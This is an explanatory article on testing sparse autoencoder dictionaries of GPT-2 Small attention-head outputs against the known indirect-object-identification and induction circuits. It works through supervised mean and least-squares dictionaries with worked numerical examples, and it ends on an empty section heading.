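# Testing sparse dictionaries of attention outputs against known transformer circuits

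## Attention outputs, sparse dictionaries and two known circuits

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activations of a larger one as a sum of a few directions from a long, learned dictionary. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to recover the algorithms inside trained networks, apply SAEs to language models because single neurons and other components often have several unrelated functions. Ideally, each dictionary entry, or latent, would stand for one thing the model computes with, such as a particular name or the fact that a word has already occurred. But an SAE is trained without labels, and nothing in its training ensures this.

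The usual scores don't show whether a dictionary has separated the features a model uses. They measure how closely the rebuilt activations match the originals, how few latents are active at once, and how easily people can label the latents. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, object that such scores have only a conjectured link to those features, and they describe a dictionary that would score very well on the first two measures and still be useless. Their example uses prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", for which GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, ranks "Mary" above "John" as the next word. Three attributes describe these prompts: the name that occurs once (the indirect object, IO), the name that occurs twice (the subject, S), and which of the two comes first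 (Pos). A dictionary with a separate latent for every combination of the three would need about 100,000 latents. It would rebuild each activation almost perfectly with a single active latent, but it wouldn't separate the attributes. Changing Mary to Alice and nothing else would mean replacing that latent with the one for a different combination.

For a few behaviours, a dictionary can be checked against evidence obtained without any SAE. Researchers have traced which components of a model carry which information and tested the account, called a circuit, by interfering with those components. If a circuit passes the identity of the repeated name through a known component, a good dictionary for that component should have latents that carry the identity, and changing those latents should change the model's answer in the expected way. Makelov and colleagues add a benchmark, a supervised dictionary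 computed from labelled prompts. Two circuits matter most here. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reverse-engineered how GPT-2 Small handles sentences like the one about Mary and John, a task called indirect object identification (IOI). *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied induction, the continuation of a pattern from earlier in the text. Researchers still use the IOI circuit as a reference. For example, *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) took its test heads in the Pythia models from an IOI circuit. Both circuits consist mostly of attention heads, so the outputs of those heads are the natural place to test a dictionary.

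### What an attention head reads and writes

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and maintains one vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer computes an output from the stream and adds it back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Attention layers, which move information between tokens, alternate with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token separately. Each attention layer has several heads that run in parallel. GPT-2 Small has 12 attention layers with 12 heads each. Its stream has 768 dimensions, and each head works in 64.

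Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, break a head's work into steps. Write $x_i$ for the stream at token $i$. Three matrices turn it into a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. Then

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad h_i = W_O\, z_i .$$

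A large dot product between the query at token $i$ and the key at token $j$ gives token $j$ a large weight. The softmax makes the weights positive and makes them sum to one. Only tokens up to and including $i$ receive weight, because the model has no access to later tokens. The head then averages the values with those weights. Most SAE work on attention calls this average, $z_i$, the attention output. The output matrix $W_O$ maps $z_i$ from 64 dimensions back to 768, and the layer adds the result to the residual stream.

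Queries and keys determine where a head takes information from, and values and the output matrix determine what information it moves. Because these two functions are separable, any dictionary of $z$ is limited in what it can explain. It may show that a head moved "Mary" to the end of the sentence, but not why the head attended to "Mary", which depends on the queries and keys.

An attention head can use the outputs of heads in earlier layers, because it reads from the residual stream to which they have added. Elhage and colleagues distinguish Q-, K- and V-composition, according to whether the earlier head's output enters through the later head's queries, keys or values. Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, while V-composition changes what it carries. Induction needs K-composition, and the IOI circuit uses all three.

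### Heads and features do not pair off

A dictionary of attention outputs is useful mainly if heads do more than one job. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) looked at the ten latents most strongly tied to each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small. All ten were closely related for only 14 heads, so they estimate that about 90% of the heads do at least two different things. Because this estimate relies on human judgement of SAE latents, it isn't independent evidence that SAEs are right. However, they checked one head without an SAE. The latents of head 10.2 (head 2 of layer 10, counting both from zero) suggested that it copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 ... Image 5/8", and completes web addresses. The researchers built a set of prompts for each behaviour and removed each head of layer 10 in turn. Removing 10.2 harmed performance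 the most on both sets.

The standard explanation is superposition. A space of 64 dimensions has room for only 64 mutually perpendicular directions, but if few features are active at any one time, a model can give many more features slightly overlapping directions with little interference. He, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* that superposition also occurs across attention heads, with a single unit of work spread over several of them. This is possible because the outputs of the heads in a layer are added together. They trained a replacement for attention layers made of thousands of tiny heads, each writing in one direction, and found that about 25% of these units drew on more than one of the original heads. In the small model Pythia-160M, one unit that predicts "you" by induction was split almost evenly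 between heads 5.0 and 5.7. The 25% figure depends on the learned units being the right ones, which is the same kind of assumption that SAEs need. They also cite a constructed network known to pack five units into two heads, which shows that the phenomenon can occur, but how common it is in real models is less certain.

### The sparse autoencoder

Let $a$ be an activation with $n$ numbers in it. An SAE has $m$ latents, usually many more than $n$. Its encoder computes how active each latent is, and its decoder adds up the corresponding directions:

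$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat a = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} f_j\, d_j .$$

The ReLU function sets negative numbers to zero, so most of the $f_j$ are zero on any given input. The direction $d_j$ is column $j$ of the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$. The vector $\hat a$ is the reconstruction, and the error term is $\varepsilon = a - \hat a$. Kissane and colleagues put $\hat a + \varepsilon$ back into the model, which leaves its behaviour unchanged, and then switch off one latent at a time. Any change in behaviour must come from that latent.

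Training minimises

$$\lVert a - \hat a \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

over many activations. The first term punishes bad reconstruction. The second, the sparsity penalty, is the sum of the latent activations times a constant $\lambda$, and it pushes the SAE towards few active latents. The directions $d_j$ must have length one, since otherwise training could shrink every $f_j$, lengthen every $d_j$ to compensate, and reduce the penalty without making anything sparser.

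The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate how strongly latents are active, an effect called shrinkage. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, illustrate it with a single latent whose true strength is 1. With $\lambda = 1$ the loss is $(1-f)^2 + f$, which is smallest at $f = 1/2$, so the SAE's estimate is half the true strength, even though $f = 1$ would give a perfect reconstruction. Their gated SAE computes separately which latents are active and how strongly, and applies the penalty only to the first computation. The TopK SAE of *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest latents. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) also adopted this approach to avoid shrinkage.

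The choice of which activation to feed the SAE affects every later comparison with a circuit. Makelov and colleagues train one SAE per head, on 64-dimensional vectors, with 1,024 latents when the training data come from IOI prompts and 8,192 when they come from general text. This suits the circuit, because Wang and colleagues assign roles to individual heads, but it handles features spread over several heads badly, because each SAE receives only one head's part of the feature. Kissane and colleagues join the $z$ vectors of all 12 heads in a layer into one vector of 768 numbers and train a single SAE on that, so a latent can span heads. To estimate each head's share of a latent, they split its direction $d_j$ into 12 slices of 64 numbers and divide the length of that head's slice by the sum of all 12 lengths. They train on activations from before the output matrix $W_O$ so that they can separate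 the heads in this way. Because $W_O$ is linear, they expect the same features after it, but by then the heads' contributions are combined.

### Patching and ablation

Researchers test claims about circuits and dictionaries with interventions. They change an activation partway through the model's computation, let the rest run, and observe the effect on the output. For IOI, the usual measure is the logit difference. A logit is the model's raw score for a possible next token, and the logit difference is the IO name's logit minus the S name's. It is positive when "Mary" scores higher than "John". The logit difference can shift even when the top prediction stays the same, so it can detect components whose contributions are too small to change the answer.

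Activation patching replaces an activation in the model's run on one prompt with the corresponding activation from a run on another. If patching a head's output from a sentence about Alice and John into the sentence about Mary and John makes the model answer "Alice", that output carries the IO name. Wang and colleagues also use path patching, a narrower version in which the change travels from one head to a chosen destination without passing through other attention heads.

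Ablation removes information instead of swapping it. Zero ablation replaces an activation with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over a set of prompts. Wang and colleagues prefer mean ablation because later components may depend on the average as a constant offset, and because zero ablation gave them noisy results. Mean ablation erases only what varies within the chosen set. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so an average over IOI prompts keeps the signal that there is a repeat. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over prompts with three different names, and did so within each sentence template to keep the grammar intact. Makelov and colleagues average over the IOI prompts themselves, which removes little more than which name is repeated and where it appears.

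SAE scores also depend on the baseline. The SAEs that Kissane and colleagues trained on GPT-2 Small had 3 to 21 active latents on average, depending on the layer, and recovered between 76% and 99% of the model's performance on general text, with zero ablation as the 0% mark. Zero-ablating a whole attention layer does a lot of damage, so even a mediocre reconstruction scores well by comparison. Makelov and colleagues use a stricter baseline, mean ablation.

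### Induction

If "Harry Potter" has appeared in a text and "Harry" appears again, "Potter" is a good guess for the next token. In general, after A B ... A, induction predicts B. It works for any A and B, including random tokens that never occur together in ordinary text, so a table of common word pairs cannot explain it.

The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. When the model reaches B, a previous-token head attends one step back and writes information about A into B's residual stream. At the second A, the induction head forms a query from the current token, A. Its key at B contains the information that A came before, so the query and key match, and the head attends to B. Its value at B carries B's identity, which the output matrix turns into a higher logit for B. This is K-composition, because the previous-token head acts through the induction head's keys. *On the Emergence of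 Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that one layer is not enough because B and the second A share no information at the start, so a query and a key have nothing to match on.

Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by behaviour. On a repeated random sequence of tokens, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying). The definition does not specify how the head does this. Elhage and colleagues note a second possible algorithm, based on arithmetic with position embeddings, for models that put those embeddings in the residual stream, as GPT-2 does. This algorithm would require heads that act through the induction heads' queries. Wang and colleagues looked for such heads in GPT-2 Small and found no significant effect in IOI, but they did find two previous-token heads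 that act through the keys.

Olsson and colleagues found causal evidence in small models that induction heads account for much of in-context learning, meaning the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets more text. Their evidence for large models was correlational. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) adds some causal evidence for larger models. In Llama-3-8B, blocking only the induction attention pattern in 1% of the induction heads hurt performance on pattern tasks about as much as removing those heads entirely. In InternLM2-20B, the two results were within 4.1% of each other. Most of what those heads contribute to such tasks apparently depends on that pattern.

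### Indirect object identification

Wang and colleagues generated IOI prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these prompts, GPT-2 Small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and gave the IO name a higher logit than the S name in 99.3% of cases. Its average probability for the IO name was only 49%, because many other words can follow "gave a drink to". The IO name comes first in the Mary and John sentence, and Makelov and colleagues label this order ABB. They label the order in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" BAB.

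A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues argue that 26 heads in seven classes implement this procedure.

| Class | Heads (layer.head) | Acts at | Attends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" |
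| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" |
| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" |
| Negative name-mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | "Mary" |
| Backup name-mover | eight heads in layers 9 to 11, among them 10.2 | final "to" | the names, in varying proportions |

The circuit starts at the second "John", where duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. Induction heads get the same information indirectly, by attending to "went", which a previous-token head has already marked as the token after "John". Ordinarily this would raise the odds of "went" as the next token. Here the circuit uses the output as a pointer to the first "John" and as a sign that the name is a repeat, a use that nobody had described before. Head 5.5 therefore belongs to both reference circuits, and its latents may look different depending on which circuit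 the experimenter has in mind.

The S-inhibition heads carry this information to the end of the sentence. They act at the final "to", attend mainly to the second "John" (with an average weight of 0.51), and write a signal that enters the queries of the name-mover heads and lowers their attention to "John". The signal has two parts: which name to avoid (the token signal) and which position to avoid (the position signal). To separate them, Wang and colleagues patched in S-inhibition outputs from altered prompts. From a baseline of 3.55, an unrelated token signal reduced the logit difference to 2.45. Inverting the position signal alone took it to −0.99, so that the model now preferred "John". With both inverted it was −3.16. The formula

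$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\, S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, S_{\text{tok}}$$

fits all the combinations with an average error of 7% of the baseline. Each variable is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the inverted one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 for an unrelated name. A dictionary of the S-inhibition outputs therefore has two variables to find, Pos and S, and Pos should matter more than twice as much.

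The position signal seems to come from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Patching in their outputs from prompts with an altered position signal produced at least 88% of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads directly. Patching in their outputs from prompts with other names in the same positions produced less than 8% of that drop.

With "John" suppressed, the name-mover heads attend to "Mary" at an average weight of 0.59 and copy that name. Wang and colleagues tested the copying separately by feeding name tokens through each head's value and output matrices. The same name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

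The other two classes make the circuit hard to test. Negative name-movers also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit, perhaps to limit the loss from confident mistakes, though Wang and colleagues offer this only as speculation. Backup name-movers copy the name when the ordinary ones fail. One of them is 10.2, the head that also copies digits and completes web addresses. Knocking out all three name-movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because the backups took over the copying and one negative head's effect changed sign. Removing exactly the right variable from one head may therefore barely change the model's answer, so a small effect is weak evidence that a latent is irrelevant.

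When all attention heads outside the circuit's 26 are mean-ablated and the MLPs are left running, the circuit keeps 87% of the full model's logit difference. It is a good reference but not ground truth, because a deliberate search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently. Wang and colleagues also left open what the position signal encodes. Patching in S-inhibition outputs from sentences with a longer opening, which moves both names to later positions, left the logit difference at 3.57, so the signal doesn't encode absolute position. They expected it to encode mostly the distance between the two Johns, and listed the question among the most interesting for later work.

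## Choosing the variables and building a supervised dictionary

A supervised dictionary needs labels, which researchers must choose. An IOI prompt has many properties that could be labeled, including the two names, their order, the gender people associate with each name, the place, the object and the wording of the template. Makelov and colleagues label the two names (IO and S) and their order (Pos) because the circuit that Wang and colleagues described uses them. The evidence for this choice comes from patching experiments on whole heads, so it doesn't depend on any SAE. Makelov and colleagues worry that some related benchmarks are weaker in this respect, because their concepts make sense to people but may not match the ones the model uses.

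Well-motivated attributes can still produce a poor dictionary, so the choice of attributes is treated as a hypothesis. The attributes are acceptable only if the dictionary built from them approximates the activations well and lets an experimenter change one attribute without disturbing the others.

### Where each attribute should appear

The circuit also predicts which activations carry which attribute. Makelov and colleagues work with cross-sections, which are groups of heads that share a role and that certain information must pass through. They intervene on a whole group because this has a stronger effect than intervening on a single head. For each group, they specify what an edit should do.

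| Activations | Token | Attributes that matter | Expected effect of an edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs of duplicate-token and induction heads | second "John" | S, Pos | S or Pos: lower logit difference. IO: none |
| Values of S-inhibition heads | second "John" | S, Pos | same |
| Outputs of S-inhibition heads | final "to" | S, Pos | same |
| Queries and keys of name-movers and backups | final "to" (queries), the names (keys) | S, Pos | S or Pos: little. IO: unclear |
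| Outputs of name-movers and backups | final "to" | IO | IO: a different answer. S or Pos: little |

A name-mover avoids "John" because its query at the end of the sentence and its key at "John" combine to give a low attention score. If an experimenter changes S or Pos in both vectors, as in the row on queries and keys, the two remain consistent with each other and the head should still avoid the repeated name. Changing Pos in the queries alone should make them inconsistent. Makelov and colleagues also use the queries as a separate cross-section.

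Many of these sites hold both S and Pos. This makes the task a fair test, since a dictionary can only be credited with separating two variables at a site that carries both. Makelov and colleagues found one site with all three attributes, the queries of name-mover 10.0.

Finding cross-sections this way requires a circuit that somebody has already worked out head by head. In *SAGE*, Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) replace that work with an automatic search. They take 250 pairs of prompts that differ in one attribute and use the model's gradients to estimate how much the logit difference would change if a later head received an earlier head's output from the other prompt. They keep the connections with the largest estimated changes, separate those that raise the logit difference from those that lower it, and use mean ablation to decide how many belong in each group. The search finds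 only locations, so people still have to choose the attributes. Because it estimates each effect linearly, it can also miss locations where the real effect is far from linear.

### The prompts

Makelov and colleagues generate their prompts from three templates, 216 names, 144 objects and 75 places. They use two templates for training and the third for testing, and split the names, objects and places evenly between the two sets. GPT-2 Small does about as well on the test prompts as on those of Wang and colleagues, with an average logit difference of about 3.3. Makelov and colleagues compute a dictionary from 20,000 prompts and check it on another 5,000. They do this separately for the queries, keys, values and attention outputs of all 26 heads in the circuit.

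The split checks whether a direction works outside the sentences used to compute it. An attention output averages over everything the head attends to, so it can contain traces of the place or the verb along with the name. A direction computed from sentences about arguments and fun outings might therefore work only in such sentences. If it also works in a held-out sentence about two people at their workplace, it is much more likely to represent IO = Mary in general.

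The split of the names is harder to understand, because a direction for Mary is an average over prompts that contain Mary, so a name that never occurs in training can't have one. Makelov and colleagues don't explain how they deal with this. They say one dictionary has about 500 directions. An IO and an S direction for each of the 216 names, plus two for Pos, would make 434, so the dictionary probably covers every name. In that case, the tests use new sentences but no new names. Venhoff and colleagues avoid the problem by using the same ten names throughout and changing only the template.

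### The mean dictionary

Take one site in the model, such as the output of head 9.9 at the final "to". Write $a(p)$ for its activation on prompt $p$ and $\bar a$ for the average over all prompts. The working assumption is that each attribute value adds its own direction:

$$a(p) \approx \bar a + u_{\text{IO}(p)} + u_{\text{S}(p)} + u_{\text{Pos}(p)} .$$

This has the same form as an SAE's reconstruction, with $\bar a$ in place of the decoder bias. Exactly three directions are active on every prompt, each with strength one.

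To find the direction for IO = Mary, average both sides over all prompts in which IO is Mary. The terms $\bar a$ and $u_{\text{IO}=\text{Mary}}$ are constant across those prompts. If S and Pos are independent of IO, their directions have the same average over the Mary prompts as over all prompts. That average is zero, because $\bar a$ already contains whatever the prompts have in common. What remains is

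$$u_{\text{IO}=x} = \mathbb{E}[\,a(p) \mid \text{IO}(p) = x\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,a(p)\,] .$$

The direction for a value is the mean activation over prompts with that value, minus the overall mean. Makelov and colleagues call the set of these directions a mean feature dictionary. It requires no training.

An attribute that the site doesn't carry gets directions near zero, since the Mary prompts then have the same average as all the others. So does an attribute that is present but not linearly. Suppose that one number in the activation is always 0 in ABB prompts, and in BAB prompts is +1 half the time and −1 the other half. A nonlinear classifier could read Pos from that number without error, but the number averages 0 for both values of Pos, so both directions are zero. Makelov and colleagues use a result from Belrose and colleagues (2023), who proved that the class averages are all equal exactly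 when the best logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, does no better than a constant prediction. A direction near zero can therefore mean that the attribute is absent or that it is present in a form that sums of directions can't express.

With finite data, values that should be zero are only close to zero. In 20,000 prompts, each name fills the IO slot about 90 times if all 216 names are in use, or about 190 times if half are. Averaging that many activations leaves noise of roughly 7 to 10% of the spread between individual prompts. For Pos, which has about 10,000 prompts per value, the noise is 1% of the spread.

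### A worked example

Let activations consist of two numbers, hold Pos fixed, and use separate lists of names: IO is Mary or Alice, and S is John or Bob. (With one shared list of two names, IO would determine S, and no method could separate their effects.)

| IO | S | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Mary | John | (7, 4) |
| Mary | Bob | (5, 2) |
| Alice | John | (3, 4) |
| Alice | Bob | (1, 2) |

If every combination occurs equally often, the overall mean is (4, 3). The Mary prompts average (6, 3), so the direction for Mary is (2, 0) and the one for Alice is (−2, 0). The John prompts average (5, 4), which gives (1, 1) for John and (−1, −1) for Bob. The reconstruction for Mary and John is

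$$(4,3) + (2,0) + (1,1) = (7,4),$$

which is exact, because nothing but the two names affects these activations. To change Mary into Alice, subtract Mary's direction and add Alice's:

$$(7,4) - (2,0) + (-2,0) = (3,4).$$

This is the true activation for Alice and John.

An edit modifies the activation itself rather than its reconstruction, so whatever the dictionary misses stays in place. Suppose a new sentence about Mary and John has the activation (7.3, 3.9). The dictionary still reconstructs it as (7, 4), which leaves an error term of (0.3, −0.1). The edit gives (3.3, 3.9), which is (3, 4) plus the same error term.

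The attributes are correlated in a set of eight prompts with the same activations as before: three with Mary and John, one with Mary and Bob, one with Alice and John, and three with Alice and Bob. The overall mean is still (4, 3), but the Mary prompts now average (6.5, 3.5) and the John prompts (6, 4). The mean method therefore gives (2.5, 0.5) for Mary and (2, 1) for John. Each name's direction now includes half of the other's original direction, because Mary and John usually appear together.

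The reconstruction for Mary and John then counts the shared part twice and gives (8.5, 4.5) instead of (7, 4). The error in the edit matters more for a benchmark. Changing Mary to Alice in (7, 4) gives (2, 3), exactly halfway between Alice with John and Alice with Bob. The edit should have changed only IO, but it also moved S halfway from John to Bob.

### Least squares

The alternative is to fit all the directions together, choosing those that minimise the squared reconstruction error

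$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \Big\lVert a(p_k) - \bar a - u_{\text{IO}(p_k)} - u_{\text{S}(p_k)} - u_{\text{Pos}(p_k)} \Big\rVert_2^2 .$$

This is an ordinary linear regression of activations on labels. Let $C$ be a matrix with one row per prompt and one column per attribute value, with a 1 where the prompt has that value and a 0 elsewhere. Let $A$ hold the activations, one per row, after subtraction of $\bar a$. Then

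$$U^{*} = (C^\top C)^{+} C^\top A$$

contains the directions as its rows. The symbol $+$ stands for the pseudoinverse. An ordinary inverse doesn't exist, because a constant vector can move from all the S directions to all the IO directions without changing any reconstruction. Edits are safe from this ambiguity, since they use only the difference between two directions of the same attribute. Makelov and colleagues point out that the objective resembles an SAE's, with the sparsity fixed in advance so that only the reconstruction error is left to minimise.

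At the optimum, each direction is again an average over the prompts with its value. The difference is that the average runs over what is left of the activation after subtracting both $\bar a$ and the directions of the other attributes. In the correlated example, three of the four Mary prompts contain John and one contains Bob. John's direction and Bob's are opposites, so together they contribute half of John's direction to the Mary average. The John prompts contain half of Mary's direction in the same way. Hence

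$$u_{\text{Mary}} = (2.5,\,0.5) - \tfrac12 u_{\text{John}}, \qquad u_{\text{John}} = (2,\,1) - \tfrac12 u_{\text{Mary}} .$$

The solution is (2, 0) for Mary and (1, 1) for John, as in the balanced data.

| In the correlated data | Mean | Least squares | True activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction for Mary | (2.5, 0.5) | (2, 0) | |
| Direction for John | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | |
| Reconstruction, Mary and John | (8.5, 4.5) | (7, 4) | (7, 4) |
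| Same activation, Mary changed to Alice | (2, 3) | (3, 4) | (3, 4) |

If Mary appeared only with John and Alice only with Bob, least squares would fail too, and the experimenter would need different prompts.

Makelov and colleagues recommend least squares whenever the attributes aren't independent. For IOI they prefer means because, they say, IO, S and Pos vary independently in their prompts. This is very nearly true, but the two names in a prompt have to differ. If both come from one list of $n$ names, the mean direction for IO = Mary therefore contains $-1/(n-1)$ of the direction for S = Mary. With 108 names, this contamination is below 1%. With ten names, as in SAGE, it would be 11%, but Venhoff and colleagues use least squares there instead of means.

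The mean method also gives inaccurate reconstructions when two labels overlap. For example, if an experimenter added the gender associated with the IO name as a fourth attribute, the reconstruction would include twice what Mary shares with other female names, because Mary's direction already contains it. Least squares would divide that shared part between the two labels. (Makelov and colleagues tried separate gender directions and found no benefit.) However, the mean method's IO directions stay the same whatever other attributes are included, unlike those from least squares.

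### Three ways to label the names

IO, S and Pos are one sensible way to describe who is where in the sentence. Makelov and colleagues call this the independent parametrization and compare it with two others.

The coupled parametrization has two attributes, (IO, Pos) and (S, Pos). Mary as an IO name in first place gets one direction, and Mary as an IO name in second place gets another. This is strictly more expressive, because it can imitate the independent version by adding half of the Pos direction to each name:

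$$\big(u_{\text{IO}=\text{Mary}} + \tfrac12 u_{\text{ABB}}\big) + \big(u_{\text{S}=\text{John}} + \tfrac12 u_{\text{ABB}}\big) = u_{\text{IO}=\text{Mary}} + u_{\text{S}=\text{John}} + u_{\text{ABB}} .$$

It could do better only if the effect of position differed from name to name, but that effect is apparently mostly the same across names. When Makelov and colleagues fitted both versions by least squares, one version's reconstructions explained between 91% and 100% of the variance in the other's, averaged by type of head and activation. The figure was lowest for the outputs of the induction heads.

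The coupled directions also roughly fit the formula. With an exact fit, the difference between the ABB and BAB directions for every name would point the same way as the difference between the two Pos directions. The real differences don't line up perfectly, but at the sites that carry both variables they are more similar than two random directions would be, which in 64 dimensions is about 1/8 on a scale where 1 is perfect alignment. The extra freedom of the coupled version therefore adds very little, and it makes edits clumsier because changing Pos takes two swaps instead of the one needed in the independent version.

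The third option, the names parametrization, labels the first, second and third name in the sentence. Makelov and colleagues found that it approximates the model badly, even though it looks at least as natural as the others and contains all the information, since the three names determine IO, S and Pos. They don't give a reason, but one follows from the algebra.

At the name-mover outputs, mainly IO matters. The mean method averages over all prompts where Mary comes first, which include ABB prompts, where Mary is the IO name, and BAB prompts, where Mary is the S name. The result is about half of the direction for IO = Mary, and the same goes for names in second place. For the sentence about Mary and John, the reconstruction therefore contains half of IO = Mary and half of IO = John, which leaves almost no preference between the two answers. Least squares can fix this because the third name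 is always S, so adding the directions for the first two names and subtracting the one for the third leaves only IO.

Neither method can recover Pos, because Pos depends on whether the third name equals the first or the second, which is a relation between names. In each of the three places, John appears as often in ABB prompts as in BAB prompts, and the same is true of every other name. No single name helps predict Pos, so the best approximation to Pos by a sum of single-name directions is zero. This is a serious loss at the S-inhibition heads, where Wang and colleagues found that the position signal has more than twice the effect of the name.

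The failure is useful because it shows that the test can reject a plausible set of labels. The labels must contain the right information and also divide it so that the activation can be written as a sum. The division that works here is the one the circuit analysis had already suggested.

### How the dictionary does on its own tests

A supervised dictionary used as a benchmark should pass the same tests as the dictionaries compared with it. Its reconstructions preserve most of the model's performance on the task. Its edits are compared with the true counterfactual, which patches in the activation from a run on the same prompt with only IO changed. In the 2024 version of their paper, Makelov and colleagues report that supervised edits of IO and Pos lead to the same next token as the true patch more than 80% of the time in every cross-section they tested.

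The test is not very informative for S. If the repeated name changes from John to Bob, the right answer is still Mary, so the unedited model's prediction often matches the one under the true patch. Linear probes, which are small classifiers trained to read an attribute from an activation, provide a second check. After an edit, they mostly predict the new value for the edited attribute and the old values for the other two.

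The way the edits are applied affects these results. The researchers compute all the edited activations for a cross-section beforehand and patch them in together. When they edited one head after another during a run, editing the name-movers in layer 9 also changed the activations of the name-movers in layer 10, and the layer 10 edit then made the same change again.

Venhoff and colleagues get even better results at the locations their search finds. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, their supervised dictionary scores above 0.95 for both sufficiency and necessity, and over 90% of its edits succeed. But their setting is easier because it uses ten names and a test sentence differs from a training sentence by little more than a café in place of a store. They also found a group of connections where editing S made the model predict a general word such as "the". They attribute this to the edit weakening the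 signal against the repeated name instead of redirecting it to another name.

Each supervised direction is active exactly when its label applies, so the directions have perfect interpretability scores by construction. Makelov and colleagues therefore set the harder test of explaining a name-mover's attention as a sum of interactions between directions.

### The attention score of head 10.0

Before the softmax, a head's attention score in GPT-2 Small is $q^\top k / 8$. If the query is a mean plus three directions and the key is too, the score splits into 16 terms:

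$$\frac{q^\top k}{8} \approx \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i,j} v_i^\top u_j, \qquad i, j \in \{\text{mean}, \text{IO}, \text{S}, \text{Pos}\},$$

where the $v_i$ come from the dictionary of the queries and the $u_j$ from that of the keys. For each prompt this shows which pairs of attributes raise or lower the attention to a token. Makelov and colleagues computed the terms for name-mover 10.0, from the final "to" to the first "John" and to "Mary".

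Most of the terms cluster tightly around zero. Three kinds of interaction stand out:

- S in the query with S in the key, at "John"
- Pos in the query with Pos in the key, at both names
- IO in the query with IO in the key, at "Mary"

The S and Pos interactions are expected from the circuit, because the S-inhibition heads write the name and position to avoid into the query. The negative IO interaction was a surprise. When the query contains IO = Mary, head 10.0 attends less to "Mary", the name it is supposed to copy. Head 10.0 thus suppresses both names by identity and can tell them apart only by Pos. The two name-movers in layer 9, heads 9.6 and 9.9, don't show this effect.

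Makelov and colleagues then traced where the IO information in the query comes from. They split the query of head 10.0 into the direct contributions of earlier heads, and split each contribution by attribute. This requires treating layer normalization as approximately linear, which they justify by its nearly constant scale across prompts. The S-inhibition heads contribute S and Pos but no significant IO. The IO information comes from heads 9.6 and 9.9, which copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence before layer 10 computes its queries.

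Removing IO from these queries changes the logit difference by about 0.5, as does removing S, so the effect matters for the model's output. It may also be related to backup behaviour. If copies of "Mary" from layer 9 reduce head 10.0's attention to "Mary", then knocking out the layer 9 heads should increase that attention, and 10.0 would partly compensate for the loss. Makelov and colleagues don't test this.

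The dictionary was built only from averages over labelled prompts, yet it reproduced two interactions known from the circuit and revealed a third that wasn't in the original account. For benchmarking, this is the best evidence that the three attributes are more than convenient labels. However, other ways of computing the directions gave less sparse and less readable results, so the sparsity and readability found here depend partly on the choice of method.

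### A benchmark, not the truth

People chose the attributes, and the tests don't single out one choice. The coupled and independent versions give almost the same reconstructions with different directions, and a model could use another set that works equally well. So an SAE may find a useful decomposition that looks nothing like IO, S and Pos. Makelov and colleagues therefore try not to require a one-to-one match between latents and supervised directions. But the edit tests still depend on the chosen attributes, because an experimenter needs them to define the counterfactual prompt. The researchers defend their choice by arguing that people would want to control these variables anyway and that the circuit is known to use them.

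An SAE could in principle reconstruct the activations better than the supervised dictionary, so the dictionary is not a strict upper limit. The dictionary's reconstruction is the same for every sentence with the same names in the same order, so it leaves out anything the place or the verb contributes. An SAE can capture some of that.

The fixed strengths are another simplification. They suit IOI, where a name is either in the sentence or not, but they would suit a graded property such as positive sentiment much less. Venhoff and colleagues argue that on/off directions won't do in general, and give each direction a strength of its own on each prompt. If $V$ is the matrix whose columns are the directions for that prompt's labels, the strengths that minimise the squared error are

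$$\lambda^{*} = (V^\top V)^{-1} V^\top (a - \bar a) .$$

This can only reduce the squared error, and it brings the supervised dictionary closer to an SAE, which also computes its strengths from the activation. However, the reconstruction then depends on the activation it is supposed to explain, and not on the labels alone.

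## Testing whether reconstructions preserve the task

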